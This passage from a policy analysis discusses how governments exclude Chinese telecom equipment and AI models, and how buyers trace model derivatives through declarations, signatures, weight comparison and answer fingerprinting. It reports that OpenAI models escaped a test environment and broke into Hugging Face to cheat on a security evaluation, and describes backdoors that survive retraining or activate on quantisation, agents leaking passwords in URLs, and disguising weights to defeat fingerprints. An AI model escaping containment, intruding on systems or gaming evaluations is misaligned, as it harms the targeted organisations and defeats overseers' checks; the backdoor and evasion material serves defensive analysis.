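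Any such scale is harder to apply to classified evidence, because a government might hold grade 5 proof while the public sees only grade 1 evidence. Reviewers from outside the agency that collected the evidence could examine it and announce the grade without revealing the sources. They would also need to check whether several reports come from one original source, as the briefings on Australia apparently did. The standard a court would require is a separate question, since judges often defer to governments on national security.

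A careful attacker might keep the evidence from ever rising above grade 2 by planting flaws that look like ordinary mistakes. A government that waited for attribution would then fail to act against the most skilful saboteurs. The scale reduces this problem because its first three measures don't depend on who was responsible. If a model writes dangerous code for a particular ministry, the ministry should stop using it for code whether the cause was an order from Beijing or poor training, and it can do so without accusing anyone.

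## Deciding what to exclude, and from where

A government that decides to act against a supplier can exclude it from a few sensitive places, from everything the state buys, or from the whole country. Governments differed in how far they restricted Huawei. Britain and the United States later widened their restrictions, and Germany is preparing to do so.

### Where four governments drew the line in 5G

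In January 2020 Britain allowed high-risk vendors to supply the radio access network but barred them from the core, from safety-critical networks, and from sensitive sites such as military bases and nuclear plants. It also capped their share of each operator's 5G access network at 35 percent, measured by both base stations and expected traffic. The cap guarded against dependence on Huawei while keeping it as a third large manufacturer to compete with Ericsson and Nokia.

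Australia had rejected this division 17 months earlier. Mike Burgess, who then ran its signals intelligence agency, argued that the distinction between core and edge disappears in 5G. Older networks do their sensitive processing in a few central buildings. In 5G, operators can run the same functions as software on ordinary servers and move some of them closer to the masts, so data travels less far. An attacker who controlled equipment at the edge might then be close to functions that used to be behind the core's defences. Australia therefore excluded the suppliers from the entire 5G network, but its decision did not cover Huawei equipment already in 4G networks.

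British officials replied that a function is still core wherever an operator runs it, so a rule can name functions instead of places. Their list included the software that manages the network as well as the systems that route calls. This answers the Australian objection in principle, but somebody has to keep the list current and check where each operator runs each function. The British compromise lasted less than six months, too short a time to show how well that would work, and it ended because of American chip policy rather than any breach of the core. In May 2020 the United States cut Huawei off from chips made anywhere in the world with American tools. The NCSC could no longer vouch for the equipment, and in July the government ordered Huawei out of 5G completely.

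Germany's 2024 agreement with its three largest operators sets deadlines by network function. The operators must remove Huawei and ZTE equipment from the core by the end of 2026, and replace the Chinese software that manages the access network and the links between masts and core by the end of 2029. The base stations themselves may stay. The first deadline, now a few weeks away, required little change because the operators had already largely kept Chinese equipment out of their 5G cores. The second matters more because it closes one route into the base stations, but the agreement leaves another open, since the base stations will still need Huawei's own updates.

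The United States restricted federal spending and equipment approvals rather than excluding suppliers from particular parts of the network. From August 2019 federal agencies could not buy Huawei or ZTE equipment, and from August 2020 they could not contract with companies that used it, even for unrelated work. In November 2019 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) barred carriers from spending federal subsidies on the two companies' equipment. In November 2022 it stopped approving their new equipment, and radio devices cannot be sold in the country without approval. In October 2025 it voted to refuse approval for other manufacturers' devices that contain certain components from companies on its list. A large carrier that took no subsidies could have kept its old Huawei equipment throughout, but few large carriers had any.

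American officials have since used the approvals system against a whole category of foreign products. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) cites the December 2025 restrictions on new foreign-made drones and components, and complains that by then police forces, farmers and power companies were already flying drones from the Chinese company DJI.

### AI exclusions by December 2026

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) issued its order against DeepSeek under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which lets the government exclude a supplier from federal purchasing and remove its products. The order covers DeepSeek, its affiliates and "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations", according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI From Their Systems* (2026). It exempts national security systems,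 to which other rules apply. It does not restrict use by private companies or individuals, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026).

Most of DHS's reasons concern the hosted service. It wrote that DeepSeek's servers are in China, that its sign-up process collects personal information, that prompts could reveal government programmes, and that researchers had found critical flaws in the iPhone app. None of this applies to a copy of the weights on an American server. DHS's only concern about the models themselves was that they "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". A model file can carry malware only if its format can run hidden commands when a computer loads it, as some older formats can. Newer formats such as safetensors store only numbers, so using one removes most of that risk.

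The clause on third-party products extends the order to derivatives. For example, an agency could not avoid the order by buying Perplexity's retrained version of R1. The clause is less clear about a model built on Meta's Llama and trained on R1's answers, because that model contains none of DeepSeek's weights.

Agencies had 60 days from the order's issue to ask for an exception, and CISA decides each request. The signed order is dated 24 July, but DHS published it on 20 October. If the 60 days ran from July, they ended in September, when the companies that sell to agencies had probably never seen the order. Until removal is complete, DHS encourages agencies to monitor their traffic and log unusual activity.

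| Place | Who must comply | Does it reach downloaded weights? | Date or stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| US civilian agencies | Agencies, and suppliers whose products they use | Yes, including products built on DeepSeek | Order signed July 2026, published October |
| US, No Adversarial AI Act | All federal agencies | Yes, for any listed developer | Bill of June 2025; not passed by 19 October 2026 |
| US states, including Texas, New York and Virginia | State employees, on government devices | Mainly apps and websites | From January 2025 |
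| Australia | Federal government bodies | Covers DeepSeek "products" without a separate rule for weights | February 2025 |
| Taiwan | Agencies, public schools, state companies, critical infrastructure | No separate rule for weights | Early 2025 |
| South Korea | Individual ministries | No; ministries blocked the service | February 2025 |
| Czechia | State bodies; critical infrastructure under a formal warning | No, if the model runs locally and cannot contact DeepSeek's servers | July 2025 |
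| Italy | DeepSeek, for the data of everyone in Italy | No | January 2025 |

Czechia's cybersecurity agency warned against DeepSeek's apps, websites and programming interfaces. Unlike the American order, its warning exempted openly available models that users run on their own machines without any connection to the company. Taiwan's restrictions covered the widest range of organizations, including critical infrastructure operators and state companies, which handle more than government data.

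South Korea also showed that an exclusion can be conditional. Besides the ministries' blocks, its privacy regulator had new downloads of the DeepSeek app suspended in February 2025 because the company had sent users' data abroad without proper consent. The complaint was about something DeepSeek could fix, and downloads resumed in April after the company changed its practices.

American states and individual federal offices acted before the federal government as a whole did. Texas issued the first state ban on 31 January 2025, and Governor Greg Abbott cited "data-harvesting AI" as the reason, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025). The House of Representatives restricted DeepSeek on its staff's devices. Several Commerce Department bureaus told employees not to even view its website, according to Engadget's *Commerce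 Department divisions reportedly ban DeepSeek from government devices*. These rules suit an app on a phone, but an employee who uses a city's help desk tool would not know whether it runs on a Chinese model, and most of the rules do not require anyone to find out.

The No Adversarial AI Act would replace bans on single companies with a published list of AI from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Akin's *U.S. Lawmakers Introduce No Adversarial AI Act* (2025) describes its exceptions for research, testing, counter-terrorism and mission-critical work. An agency that used an exception would have to notify Congress and the White House budget office in writing, which section 1532 of the 2026 defence act does not require. On 19 October 2026, the House Select Committee on China published a statement by John Moolenaar, a sponsor, that still described what the bill would do "if passed".

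Congress could also use the fiscal 2027 defence bill to enact exclusions. The full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version by mid-October, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026). In July, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold noted in *The NDAA* (2026) that the drafts deal with AI procurement, autonomous weapons and adversaries' AI capabilities.

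### What the administration has considered

In July 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" for Chinese companies that distil American models. In *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, Uren (2026) thought it seemed certain that the administration would add some of them to the Entity List. By 18 November it had taken no such step over distillation. According to *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, a Reuters story that The Jerusalem Post carried, officials were instead considering a rule that would make companies such as Airbnb state on their websites that they use Chinese models. Three people told Reuters that the aim was to discourage use without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the idea had much support.

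An Entity List designation would do little to limit the use of Chinese models, because it restricts sales to a company, not downloads from it. It might slow the developer's next model, but that is a different objective. Treasury sanctions would go further, because they can forbid Americans to deal with a company at all. That would end paid access to its hosted service and any licence negotiated with it. Copying free model weights from an American website is less clearly a dealing, and a court might decide that weights fall under the exemption for informational materials in American sanctions law.

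### What a model can reach

Britain distinguished between the core and the edge of its networks because equipment in one place could do more harm than equipment in another. A model's weights have no fixed position. The same file can draft birthday messages or control a company's payments, depending on what its owner connects it to. Anyone setting the scope of an AI exclusion therefore has to consider what the model's output can change before anyone checks it, and how long that change lasts.

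If the developer hosts the model, the user cannot isolate it, because text has to be sent to the developer for the service to work. The user can monitor what staff send and block certain documents, but has no control over the text once it is sent, so exclusion is the only complete remedy.

Customers can lose access to hosted models from American suppliers as well as Chinese ones. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to let any foreign person use two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality, so it switched both models off for customers worldwide, as Khawam recounts. A European government that judged suppliers by whether their home state could cut off service would have to count this against American companies.

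**Local weights without network access.** The user runs the model on a machine that cannot open outgoing connections. Even a model with a perfect backdoor then has no direct way to send data to its developer or receive orders from it. This requires a file format that cannot run commands, software from a trusted source to run the model, and a tested firewall. Hugging Face did something close to this in July 2026, after intruders broke into its systems. It ran Zhipu's GLM-5.2 on its own hardware to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions. According to Uren, this took hours instead of days, and the company could guarantee that none of its sensitive data went elsewhere.

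An isolated model can still give wrong answers. In a hospital, it could leave an allergy out of a patient's summary, by accident or because of a trigger in the notes. The hospital can reduce this risk by comparing a sample of summaries with those of another developer's model and having staff check any differences. Random samples are much better at catching common errors than at catching rare, targeted ones.

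**An agent with tools and credentials** cannot be strictly isolated, because it is useful only if it can reach other systems. Suppose a company lets its agent read internal files and fetch web pages. A hijacked or backdoored agent can put a password into the address of a page it requests, and whoever runs that website can read the password in the server's records. The traffic looks like ordinary browsing. The company can prevent this particular theft by restricting the agent to a short list of approved sites.

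The company also gives the agent its own account with only the permissions the task needs, issues short-lived credentials, requires a person to approve payments and deletions, and keeps a log that the agent can't alter. These controls limit the damage from a planted backdoor, a hijacking or a mistake, so they are worth having for an American model too. They don't help much against harmful actions that the agent is allowed to take. For example, a purchasing agent could slightly favour one supplier without the log showing any breach of the rules.

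Burgess's objection is stronger for agents than it was for 5G. Moving a core function to the edge of a phone network takes engineering work, while an administrator can give a model new permissions in a few minutes. If Airbnb let its guest assistant issue refunds or change bookings, it would move Qwen to a more sensitive position without altering the model. An approval for "customer service" would no longer describe what the model does. A rule about scope would have to specify the model's permissions and require a new review when they change.

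**Code that outlives the model.** Isolation is least useful here, because the company takes the code out of the isolated machine and runs it elsewhere, often with far more access than the model ever had. An example with invented numbers shows how the risk accumulates. A company accepts 500 changes a week from a coding model, one in 1,000 contains an exploitable flaw, and reviewers catch 80 percent of the flaws:

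1. In a year the company accepts 26,000 changes, of which 26 contain a flaw.
2. The reviewers catch about 21, so about 5 reach the product.
3. If the company drops the model at the end of the year, those 5 remain.

The useful control is to treat every change as untrusted until someone has reviewed it, as companies already do with outside contractors. Automated scanners, tests and a second model from another developer can help with the review, but they are better at finding familiar kinds of flaws than mistakes in a particular product's logic. For software in a power grid or a weapons system, review would have to catch nearly everything, so a government might reasonably refuse code from a distrusted developer's model.

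Britain's 35 percent cap has only a loose equivalent for AI models, which is a cap on the share of a company's work that one model does. This would limit the disruption if the company had to stop using the model, but keeping a tested substitute ready would provide most of the same benefit.

### Where a rule can bite once weights are public

Governments cannot recall model weights that thousands of people have copied. They can only act on the companies that distribute the model and the organisations that use it.

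| Point of enforcement | What a rule there would reach | What would escape it |
|---|---|---|
| App stores | Consumers who install the developer's app | The website; downloaded weights |
| Cloud hosts | Companies that pick a ready-made model from the host's catalogue | Weights that customers upload themselves; private servers |
| Model repositories | New downloads from American sites | Existing copies; foreign mirrors; renamed derivatives |
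| Federal contractors | Products and services that the government buys | Everyone else; use outside government work, depending on the clause |
| Critical infrastructure operators | The uses in which failure would do most damage | Their suppliers, unless the rule also covers them |

App stores are the easiest place to enforce an exclusion, because two American companies, Apple and Google, control most of them. DeepSeek's app disappeared from both companies' stores in Italy as the country's data protection authority was opening its case. In June 2025, Berlin's data protection commissioner tried to have the app removed by reporting it to both companies as illegal content.

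Exclusions could also apply to cloud hosts. Airbnb told Reuters that it runs its Chinese models only through approved American providers, so an order to those providers could have stopped that use within days. Providers know which models are in their own catalogues, but they would normally have to search customers' files to learn which models customers have loaded onto rented machines. Searching by hash would find only exact copies, because even a little further training changes the hash completely.

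A government could ask the companies that host the models to take more security precautions instead of banning the models. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, recommends that the Commerce Department set security testing practices for cloud companies that deploy models from untrusted developers. It also recommends that the department publish a risk assessment of each advanced Chinese system within 72 hours of its release. That would help companies decide quickly, but while 72 hours is enough to test capabilities and safeguards, it is far too short for a serious search for backdoors.

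A ban on repositories looks worse. Hugging Face is an American company and would have to obey it, but Alibaba runs a large repository in China. Companies determined to have the newest Qwen would download it there, perhaps getting a copy that nobody had checked. The ban would also obstruct the researchers who look for backdoors. In the United States, it would face a constitutional challenge, because courts have treated source code as speech in some cases and have not yet decided whether model weights are similar.

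Contract rules work differently because the buyer can demand a promise from the seller. How much they cover depends on the wording. The 2018 telecom law covered a contractor's whole business, whereas section 1532 covers only its work on the contract. The broader wording would force a company that sells desks to the government to examine its marketing software. It would put more pressure on the market but also cover many uses that pose no risk to the government.

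Regulators of critical infrastructure are best placed to base rules on what a model is used for. They already inspect power companies and banks, and can ask what a model is connected to as well as who made it. They could allow a Chinese model to summarise maintenance manuals on an isolated machine but forbid it to change settings in a control room.

### A broad ban or standards for every model

The case for a broad ban begins with the weaknesses of the alternatives. No scanner can rule out a backdoor, permissions change faster than regulators can follow, and a list of forbidden functions would lead to disputes over every borderline use. A rule banning named developers is short, and an official can apply it without understanding models. Acting early also avoids the problem faced by the FCC and the drone regulators, whose restrictions came after thousands of buyers already relied on the products.

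A broad ban also has drawbacks that a buyer notices immediately. Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 because its analysis required submitting real attack commands, which the leading American models' safeguards blocked. The providers could not tell a victim from an attacker. Uren opposes an outright ban for this reason, and because the Chinese models are cheaper and run on the user's own machines. An American open-weight model of similar quality would meet the same need. Until there is one, a ban would leave some defenders worse equipped than the criminals, who will use the Chinese model anyway.

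The same incident also supports rules that apply to every model, because a rule based on origin would not have applied to the intruders. They were OpenAI models that had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face to cheat on a security evaluation.

American law already contains the beginnings of such standards. The 2026 defence act orders the Pentagon to write AI security requirements that cover data poisoning, tampering and insider threats, and to apply them to contractors whatever the origin of their models. It also orders a common method for assessing the models the department uses, with stricter assessment for riskier uses. A bipartisan Senate bill would add reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*).

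However, these standards will be slow to take effect. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the assessment method is not due until June 2027 and that the Pentagon need not finish assessing its major systems until January 2028, while developers release new models many times a year. The act also counts a system as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year. An agent with access to sensitive networks might never be assessed if only a dozen officers used it. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth has meanwhile told the department that moving too slowly is the greater risk.

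Standards are also only as good as the tests behind them. A developer working for a hostile state could meet every published requirement and still hide a trigger in its model. Excluding a supplier out of distrust adds protection against that threat that testing cannot. It adds much less where the likely harm is hijacking, careless code or a leaked password, which are the problems testers have actually measured.

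A government can combine the two approaches. Controlling permissions, reviewing code and limiting outgoing connections make sense for every model. Excluding models by origin is easiest to defend for services hosted in the distrusted country, where the user has no controls of its own, and for the few functions in which one hidden trigger could cause a disaster.

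## Finding where an excluded model is in use

American carriers had to report their Chinese equipment before the government could pay to remove it. The 2020 law that created the removal programme requires any provider of broadband or mobile service that has obtained equipment on the FCC's list since August 2018 to report each year what the equipment is, where it is and who supplied it. By 2022 the FCC had identified at least 24,000 pieces of Huawei and ZTE equipment at 8,400 locations, according to Cybersecurity Dive. It had also accepted 162 applicants for reimbursement, including carriers, hospitals, libraries and schools.

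That kind of inventory misses equipment whose owner has no duty to report it. The House Select Committee on China's *Stranger Pings* (2026) examined the American subsidiaries of China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom. Between 2019 and 2022 the FCC had refused or revoked their licences to sell telecom services, but it did not make them remove any equipment. In 2025 China Telecom's subsidiary still had ten network sites in seven metropolitan areas, and about a quarter of its Huawei transmission equipment was still running. China Mobile's subsidiary had connections in 27 data centres. The committee also scanned the internet and found about 6,000 devices made by Ruijie, a Chinese manufacturer that is not on the FCC's list, in American networks.

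Beijing has contested the report, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Beijing contests House Salt Typhoon report as Congress weighs a wider cleanup*. However, the site lists came from the companies' own records, which the committee obtained by subpoena. The scan worked because many routers reveal their maker when another computer contacts them. A chatbot will also answer when asked which model it is, but the answer is unreliable. DeepSeek's V3 often identified itself as ChatGPT when it was released in December 2024.

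### Why models are harder to trace

A base station stands in one place, and its owner has an invoice for it. Anyone can copy a model file, and the usual ways of adapting one remove evidence of its origin:

- Renaming hides the origin from anyone who looks only at the label.
- Fine-tuning, or further training, changes the file's hash.
- Quantisation compresses a model by storing each weight less precisely, which also changes the hash.
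- Pruning removes parts of the model.
- Merging combines the weights of several models, so the result has several parents.
- Distillation copies no weights at all.

Public records fill few of these gaps. Hugging Face had about 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026, according to *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026). Uploaders may name the model they started from, but nobody verifies this, and earlier research found that more than 60 percent of models had no documented parent.

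### From Kimi K2.5 to Composer 2

Anysphere's coding model is a well-documented case of a Chinese model inside an American product. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K2.5 in January 2026. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Anysphere trained them further on a large dataset, mostly code, and then applied reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. Anysphere used the servers of Fireworks AI, an American hosting company, under what Moonshot called an "authorized commercial partnership" in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026). Anysphere launched the result in March as Composer 2 and did not mention Kimi in the announcement.

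A developer known as Fynn discovered the connection within hours. VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model* describes how Fynn sent the Cursor program's traffic through a debugging proxy, which displays the messages an application exchanges with its servers, and found the model's identifier, which referred to Kimi, in plain text. Anysphere then confirmed the origin, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026).

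Fynn only had to read a label, not analyse the model. Anysphere could easily have changed that label, and a company that wanted to hide the model's origin probably would have. Anysphere's invoices might not have helped an investigator either, because its hosting company was American.

### Declarations, bills of materials and signatures

A customer can ask its supplier which models a product contains. This requires no technical access and works however much the supplier has retrained the model, as long as the supplier knows the model's origin and answers honestly. There is no good measure of how often both conditions hold. *Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) reports that the American AI company Writer has named Zhipu's GLM-5.2 as the base of its Palmyra x6 model but has not named a base for the earlier Palmyra X5.

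Even a cooperative company may give an incomplete answer. Bot Mutiny reports that DoorDash told the House committees its engineers had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers, but its count of deployed models left out those that cost little to run. A contract can make a false declaration expensive, but that helps little if the supplier was misled about a component it bought.

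An AI bill of materials records the declaration in a form that software can search. Two widely used formats for software inventories, CycloneDX and SPDX, added fields for AI models in 2023 and 2024. An entry for Composer 2 would list Kimi K2.5 with its version and hash, the data used for later training, and the surrounding software. If a government excluded Kimi, a customer with these inventories could find every affected product in minutes.

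The list is still only as accurate as the supplier's records. It also goes out of date when a supplier switches the model behind a hosted product, which can happen without a new sale. The list would have to include the models that generated the training text to cover distillation, and a supplier that bought its data may not know which models those were.

Cryptographic signing verifies who released a model's files. The developer signs a list of the files' hashes, and anyone can use the developer's public key to check that the files are unchanged. Changing a single weight invalidates the signature. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released a tool for signing models in April 2025.

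Signing is a poor way to find derivatives of an excluded model. If someone retrains Qwen, Alibaba's signature no longer matches, and the new developer can sign the result under its own name. Signing works better with a list of approved models, because a company can set its machines to refuse any file that lacks an approved developer's signature. A derivative of Qwen would then fail to run even if nobody had recognised it as one.

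### Comparing the weights

An inspector who has the suspect weights can compare them with those of possible parents. Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only a little, so a derivative has nearly the same numbers in the same positions as its parent. Unrelated models do not, even if they have the same shape. If **x** and **y** are the two lists of weights, their cosine similarity is

**x** · **y** / (|**x**| |**y**|)

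The score is 1 if the lists are proportional and close to 0 if they are unrelated. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool estimates the score from samples, reading 100 to 300 megabytes of a model that takes up about 15 gigabytes. A compressed copy of Mistral 7B scored 0.998 against the original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape.

The tool combines this score with three other measures. In a test on real models, it identified the correct parent of all 13 derivatives and made no false matches in 107 comparisons with unrelated models. With so few comparisons, the true rate of false matches could still be about 3 percent.

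The method can also take a merged model apart. The merged weights **y** are roughly a weighted average of the parents' weights:

**y** ≈ *a*₁**x**₁ + *a*₂**x**₂ + *a*₃**x**₃, where *a*₁ + *a*₂ + *a*₃ = 1

The tool solves for *a*, each parent model's share of the merged model. For one model whose creator had published shares of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, the tool estimated 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. It needed the correct parents on its list of candidates to do this, and it still classified the evidence for a merge as ambiguous.

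Larger changes make a model harder to recognise. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) found that the cosine measure lost almost all similarity after pruning. *SELF* (2025) used other mathematical properties of the weights and still recognised pruned relatives, as well as heavily fine-tuned ones that older methods missed. A developer can also add layers to a model and train it again, which *FNF* (2026) calls "weight repackaging". Bin Adil and Aamir's tool found no match for a model that its developer had expanded from 32 layers to 48. The *FNF* method is meant to catch such cases by comparing which parts of each model become active together.

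Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can reorder the units within its layers and adjust the connections to match. The model still gives the same answers, but its weights are in different positions, so a direct comparison with the original model's weights fails. Reordering leaves some properties of the weights unchanged, and Bin Adil and Aamir use one as a further check. They warn that published attacks have defeated fingerprints that researchers had thought robust.

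A high similarity score may not settle a dispute over whether one model was copied from another. In July 2025 an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between patterns in the weights of Huawei's Pangu Pro and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, compared with 0.3 to 0.7 for unrelated models. Huawei denied copying Qwen, and no neutral party was able to repeat the analysis. A government that excluded products on this kind of evidence would need a published threshold and a laboratory that both sides accepted.

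### Testing the answers alone

Customers of a hosted product usually cannot see the model's weights or use methods such as *AttnDiff* (2026), which compares models' internal activity. They can only send text and study the replies.

Parikh identifies models by their one-word answers to requests such as "Name a smell". Many models answer "lavender", but one that answers "petrichor" tends to give that answer again. Parikh recorded how often each of 94 models gave each answer, then matched new answers to the model most likely to have produced them. With 40 answers, the method identified the right model 92.5 percent of the time, compared with about 1 percent for guessing. A system prompt (instructions a provider adds before the user's message) lowered accuracy by 6 to 16 percentage points.

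Parikh then checked 96 services that sold access to open models through OpenRouter, an online marketplace. Of these, 92 matched the model they advertised. One that claimed to offer Meta's Llama 4 Maverick was running Google's Gemma 4. The whole audit cost $7.20.

The test finds the most similar model on its list, which may not be the parent. Palmyra X5's answers most resembled those of Alibaba's Qwen3 235B. On a typical question, they were about ten times as probable under Qwen3's profile as under the next closest model's. Parikh says this does not prove descent. The resemblance could come from inherited weights, training on Qwen's answers or similar training data.

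Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, test for descent more directly:

1. They send the same random prompts to the suspect model and its possible parent, and record the next token each produces.
2. They calculate the share of prompts on which the two agree.
3. They measure how often the suspect agrees with several unrelated models.
4. They report descent only if the suspect agrees with the possible parent significantly more often than with any of the others.

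Researchers tested this method of detecting derivatives on more than 600 models of up to 4 billion parameters. They found 80 to 90 percent of the real derivatives, and 90 to 95 percent of the matches they reported were correct. Heavy retraining can erase the similarity between a derivative and its source model. The researchers did not test the method against a developer who deliberately changed a model's answers to avoid detection. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) also found that derivatives keep more of the source model's recognisable answers than independent models do.

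A company that has banned Chinese models should also check that it receives the model it pays for. *KBF* (2026) used factual questions near the limit of a model's knowledge to detect all 155 substitutions in its tests. Of 28 real services that resell access to models, 7 gave answers inconsistent with the model they claimed to offer. A cheaper test compares how many tokens different services count in the same text, but *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026) found that this test worked perfectly on the models used to develop it but unreliably on new ones.

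| Method | Access needed | Published accuracy | After further training | Against deliberate disguise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's declaration | An answer from the supplier | No good measure | Still works | Fails if the supplier lies |
| AI bill of materials | The supplier's records | No good measure | Works if the supplier updates it | Fails if the supplier omits the model |
| Signed weights | The files, signature and public key | Practically exact for unchanged files | Original signature no longer matches | Anyone can remove it and sign again |
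| Weight comparison (Bin Adil and Aamir) | Both models' weights | 13 of 13 parents; no false match in 107 | Survives fine-tuning; can fail after pruning or added layers | Reordering defeats direct comparison |
| One-word answers (Parikh) | Freedom to ask any question | 92.5% among 94 models | Gives the nearest known model | A system prompt lowers accuracy |
| Test of descent (Nikolić and colleagues) | Next tokens for random prompts | 90–95% of matches correct; 80–90% of derivatives found | Weaker after heavy retraining | Untested |

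### When a derivative stops being the original

Anysphere says that only about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2 went into the base model. Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, started from the same Kimi K2.5 weights, but Anysphere's own training made up 85 percent of the total computing, according to Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026). *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Anysphere is now training new models from scratch.

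A regulator could set a threshold for the computing used to modify a model. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the AI Act generally treat a company that modifies a model as a provider in its own right if it uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Anysphere used about three times the original amount for Composer 2, well above that threshold. This is a reasonable way to decide who must document a model, but it does not show whether hidden behaviour has survived. Extensive training on code might leave a backdoor intact if its trigger never appeared in the training data.

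For a rule about backdoors, how the new model got its abilities matters more. Inherited weights carry the greatest risk because they can contain any behaviour the original had. In experiments by Lin and colleagues, many planted backdoors still worked after further training. Compression can even activate a backdoor. In 2024, Kazuki Egashira and colleagues built models that behaved normally until a user quantised them, then wrote insecure code. Merging often weakens a backdoor because the other models in the merge lack it, but researchers have designed backdoors that survive merging. A model that began with Moonshot's weights should therefore count as a derivative, however much training followed.

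A model trained to imitate another's answers, a process called distillation, normally learns only what those answers contain. A backdoor would usually not pass on if its trigger never appeared while the original model was producing the answers. The number sequences that transmitted a preference for owls are an exception, but they did so only between models with the same starting weights. Behaviour that appears openly in the answers passes on much more easily, which may be why CrowdStrike found similar coding flaws in a Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers. An attacker can also design a backdoor to survive distillation, as Yunjie Ge and colleagues did with image classifiers in 2021.

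Shared architecture carries the least risk. A model's architecture is the arrangement of its layers and connections, without the weights set by training. Moonshot used an architecture similar to DeepSeek V3's for Kimi K2 but trained its own weights, so Kimi K2 would not have inherited any backdoor in DeepSeek's weights. Mikel Bober-Irizar and colleagues showed in 2022 that a backdoor can also be hidden in the architecture itself and survive complete retraining. But an inspector could look for such a backdoor in the code that defines the network, which is short enough to read.

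The DHS order's clause on third-party products could cover any model that inherits an excluded model's weights, is distilled from it, or shares its architecture. A clearer rule would exclude models with inherited weights, require suppliers to disclose distillation, and allow shared architecture unless the code contained something suspicious.

### One company with three models

Suppose an American insurer wants to find every Chinese model it uses. Some employees draft letters on DeepSeek's website. Its engineers run a local model called "claims-helper", a compressed and fine-tuned copy of Qwen that a volunteer renamed. The insurer also buys a document assistant from an American vendor, which built it on Kimi and hosts it.

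| Method | DeepSeek's website | Local "claims-helper" | Purchased assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Employees may not admit to using it | Engineers may know only the new name | Finds Kimi if the vendor is honest |
| AI bill of materials | Misses it, because the insurer never bought it | Lists Qwen only if someone recorded the origin | Finds Kimi if the vendor's list is complete |
| Signature | Nothing to check | Shows that the file is not an approved release, but not what it is | Nothing to check |
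| Weight comparison | Impossible | Very likely finds Qwen | Needs the vendor's cooperation |
| Tests on answers | Unnecessary, because the site names its provider | Probably point to Qwen | May point to Kimi, if the assistant accepts unrelated questions |

To find use of DeepSeek's website, the insurer should check its network logs for connections to it, although the logs would miss employees who used their own phones.

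The purchased assistant is the hardest to check. If it only summarises documents, the insurer may be unable to ask it test questions, such as asking it to name a smell. A match with Kimi could also be misleading, because an American model that the vendor had trained on Kimi's answers might match Kimi without containing any of Moonshot's weights. The insurer should treat a match as a reason to question the vendor, not as grounds for removing the assistant.

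A vendor that refuses to hand over its weights could still allow a comparison. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool reduces a model to a fingerprint of about 1.5 megabytes, which nobody could use to run the model. The insurer's contract could let an independent laboratory compute this fingerprint on the vendor's own servers. The laboratory would also have to confirm that the fingerprinted model was the one serving customers, for example by sending the same questions to both and comparing the answers.

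## The cost and delay of removal and replacement

Once a government has traced an excluded product, someone has to pay to remove and replace it. Congress decided in 2020 that public money would cover this for small American carriers, and six years later the work is still unfinished. British and German operators have had to pay for the work themselves.

### The American programme, 2020 to 2026

Congress opened the reimbursement programme to phone and internet providers that had up to 10 million customers and had obtained Huawei or ZTE equipment by the end of June 2020. If money ran short, providers with two million customers or fewer would get priority. These smaller providers filed 126 of the approved applications. They include rural carriers, a university in Michigan, a Texas school district and Gogo, which provides internet access on business aircraft.

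| Date | Amount | What it was |
|---|---|---|
| September 2020 | $1.8 billion | Carriers' first estimate of the cost |
| December 2020 | $1.9 billion | Money appropriated by Congress |
| Early 2022 | $5.6 billion | Total requested in applications |
| Mid-2022 | $4.98 billion | Estimates the FCC accepted after review |
| July 2022 | 39.5% | Share of its approved costs that each small provider could claim |
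| March 2025 | $3.08 billion | Treasury loan to cover the shortfall |
| May 2026 | $1.49 billion | Claims approved for payment so far |
| September 2026 | $3.08 billion | Loan repaid from a spectrum auction |

The first estimate came from a survey of carriers that received federal subsidies. Three months later Congress made many other providers eligible, so part of the increase reflects a larger group of applicants. At the time of the survey, most carriers also did not yet have detailed plans for replacing whole networks, including towers, labour and disposal. Applicants who expected the government to pay had little reason to keep their estimates low, and the FCC's review cut the total by about 11 percent. The public figures do not show how much each cause contributed.

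Congress had set aside roughly what the survey suggested, but that covered less than two-fifths of the cost. A carrier with $10 million in approved costs could claim only $3.95 million and had to borrow the rest, use its own money or leave the work unfinished. Many carriers had already removed equipment because they expected repayment, and some had to cover the cost in the meantime, according to The Next Web's *A US spectrum auction just raised $3.5B* (2026).

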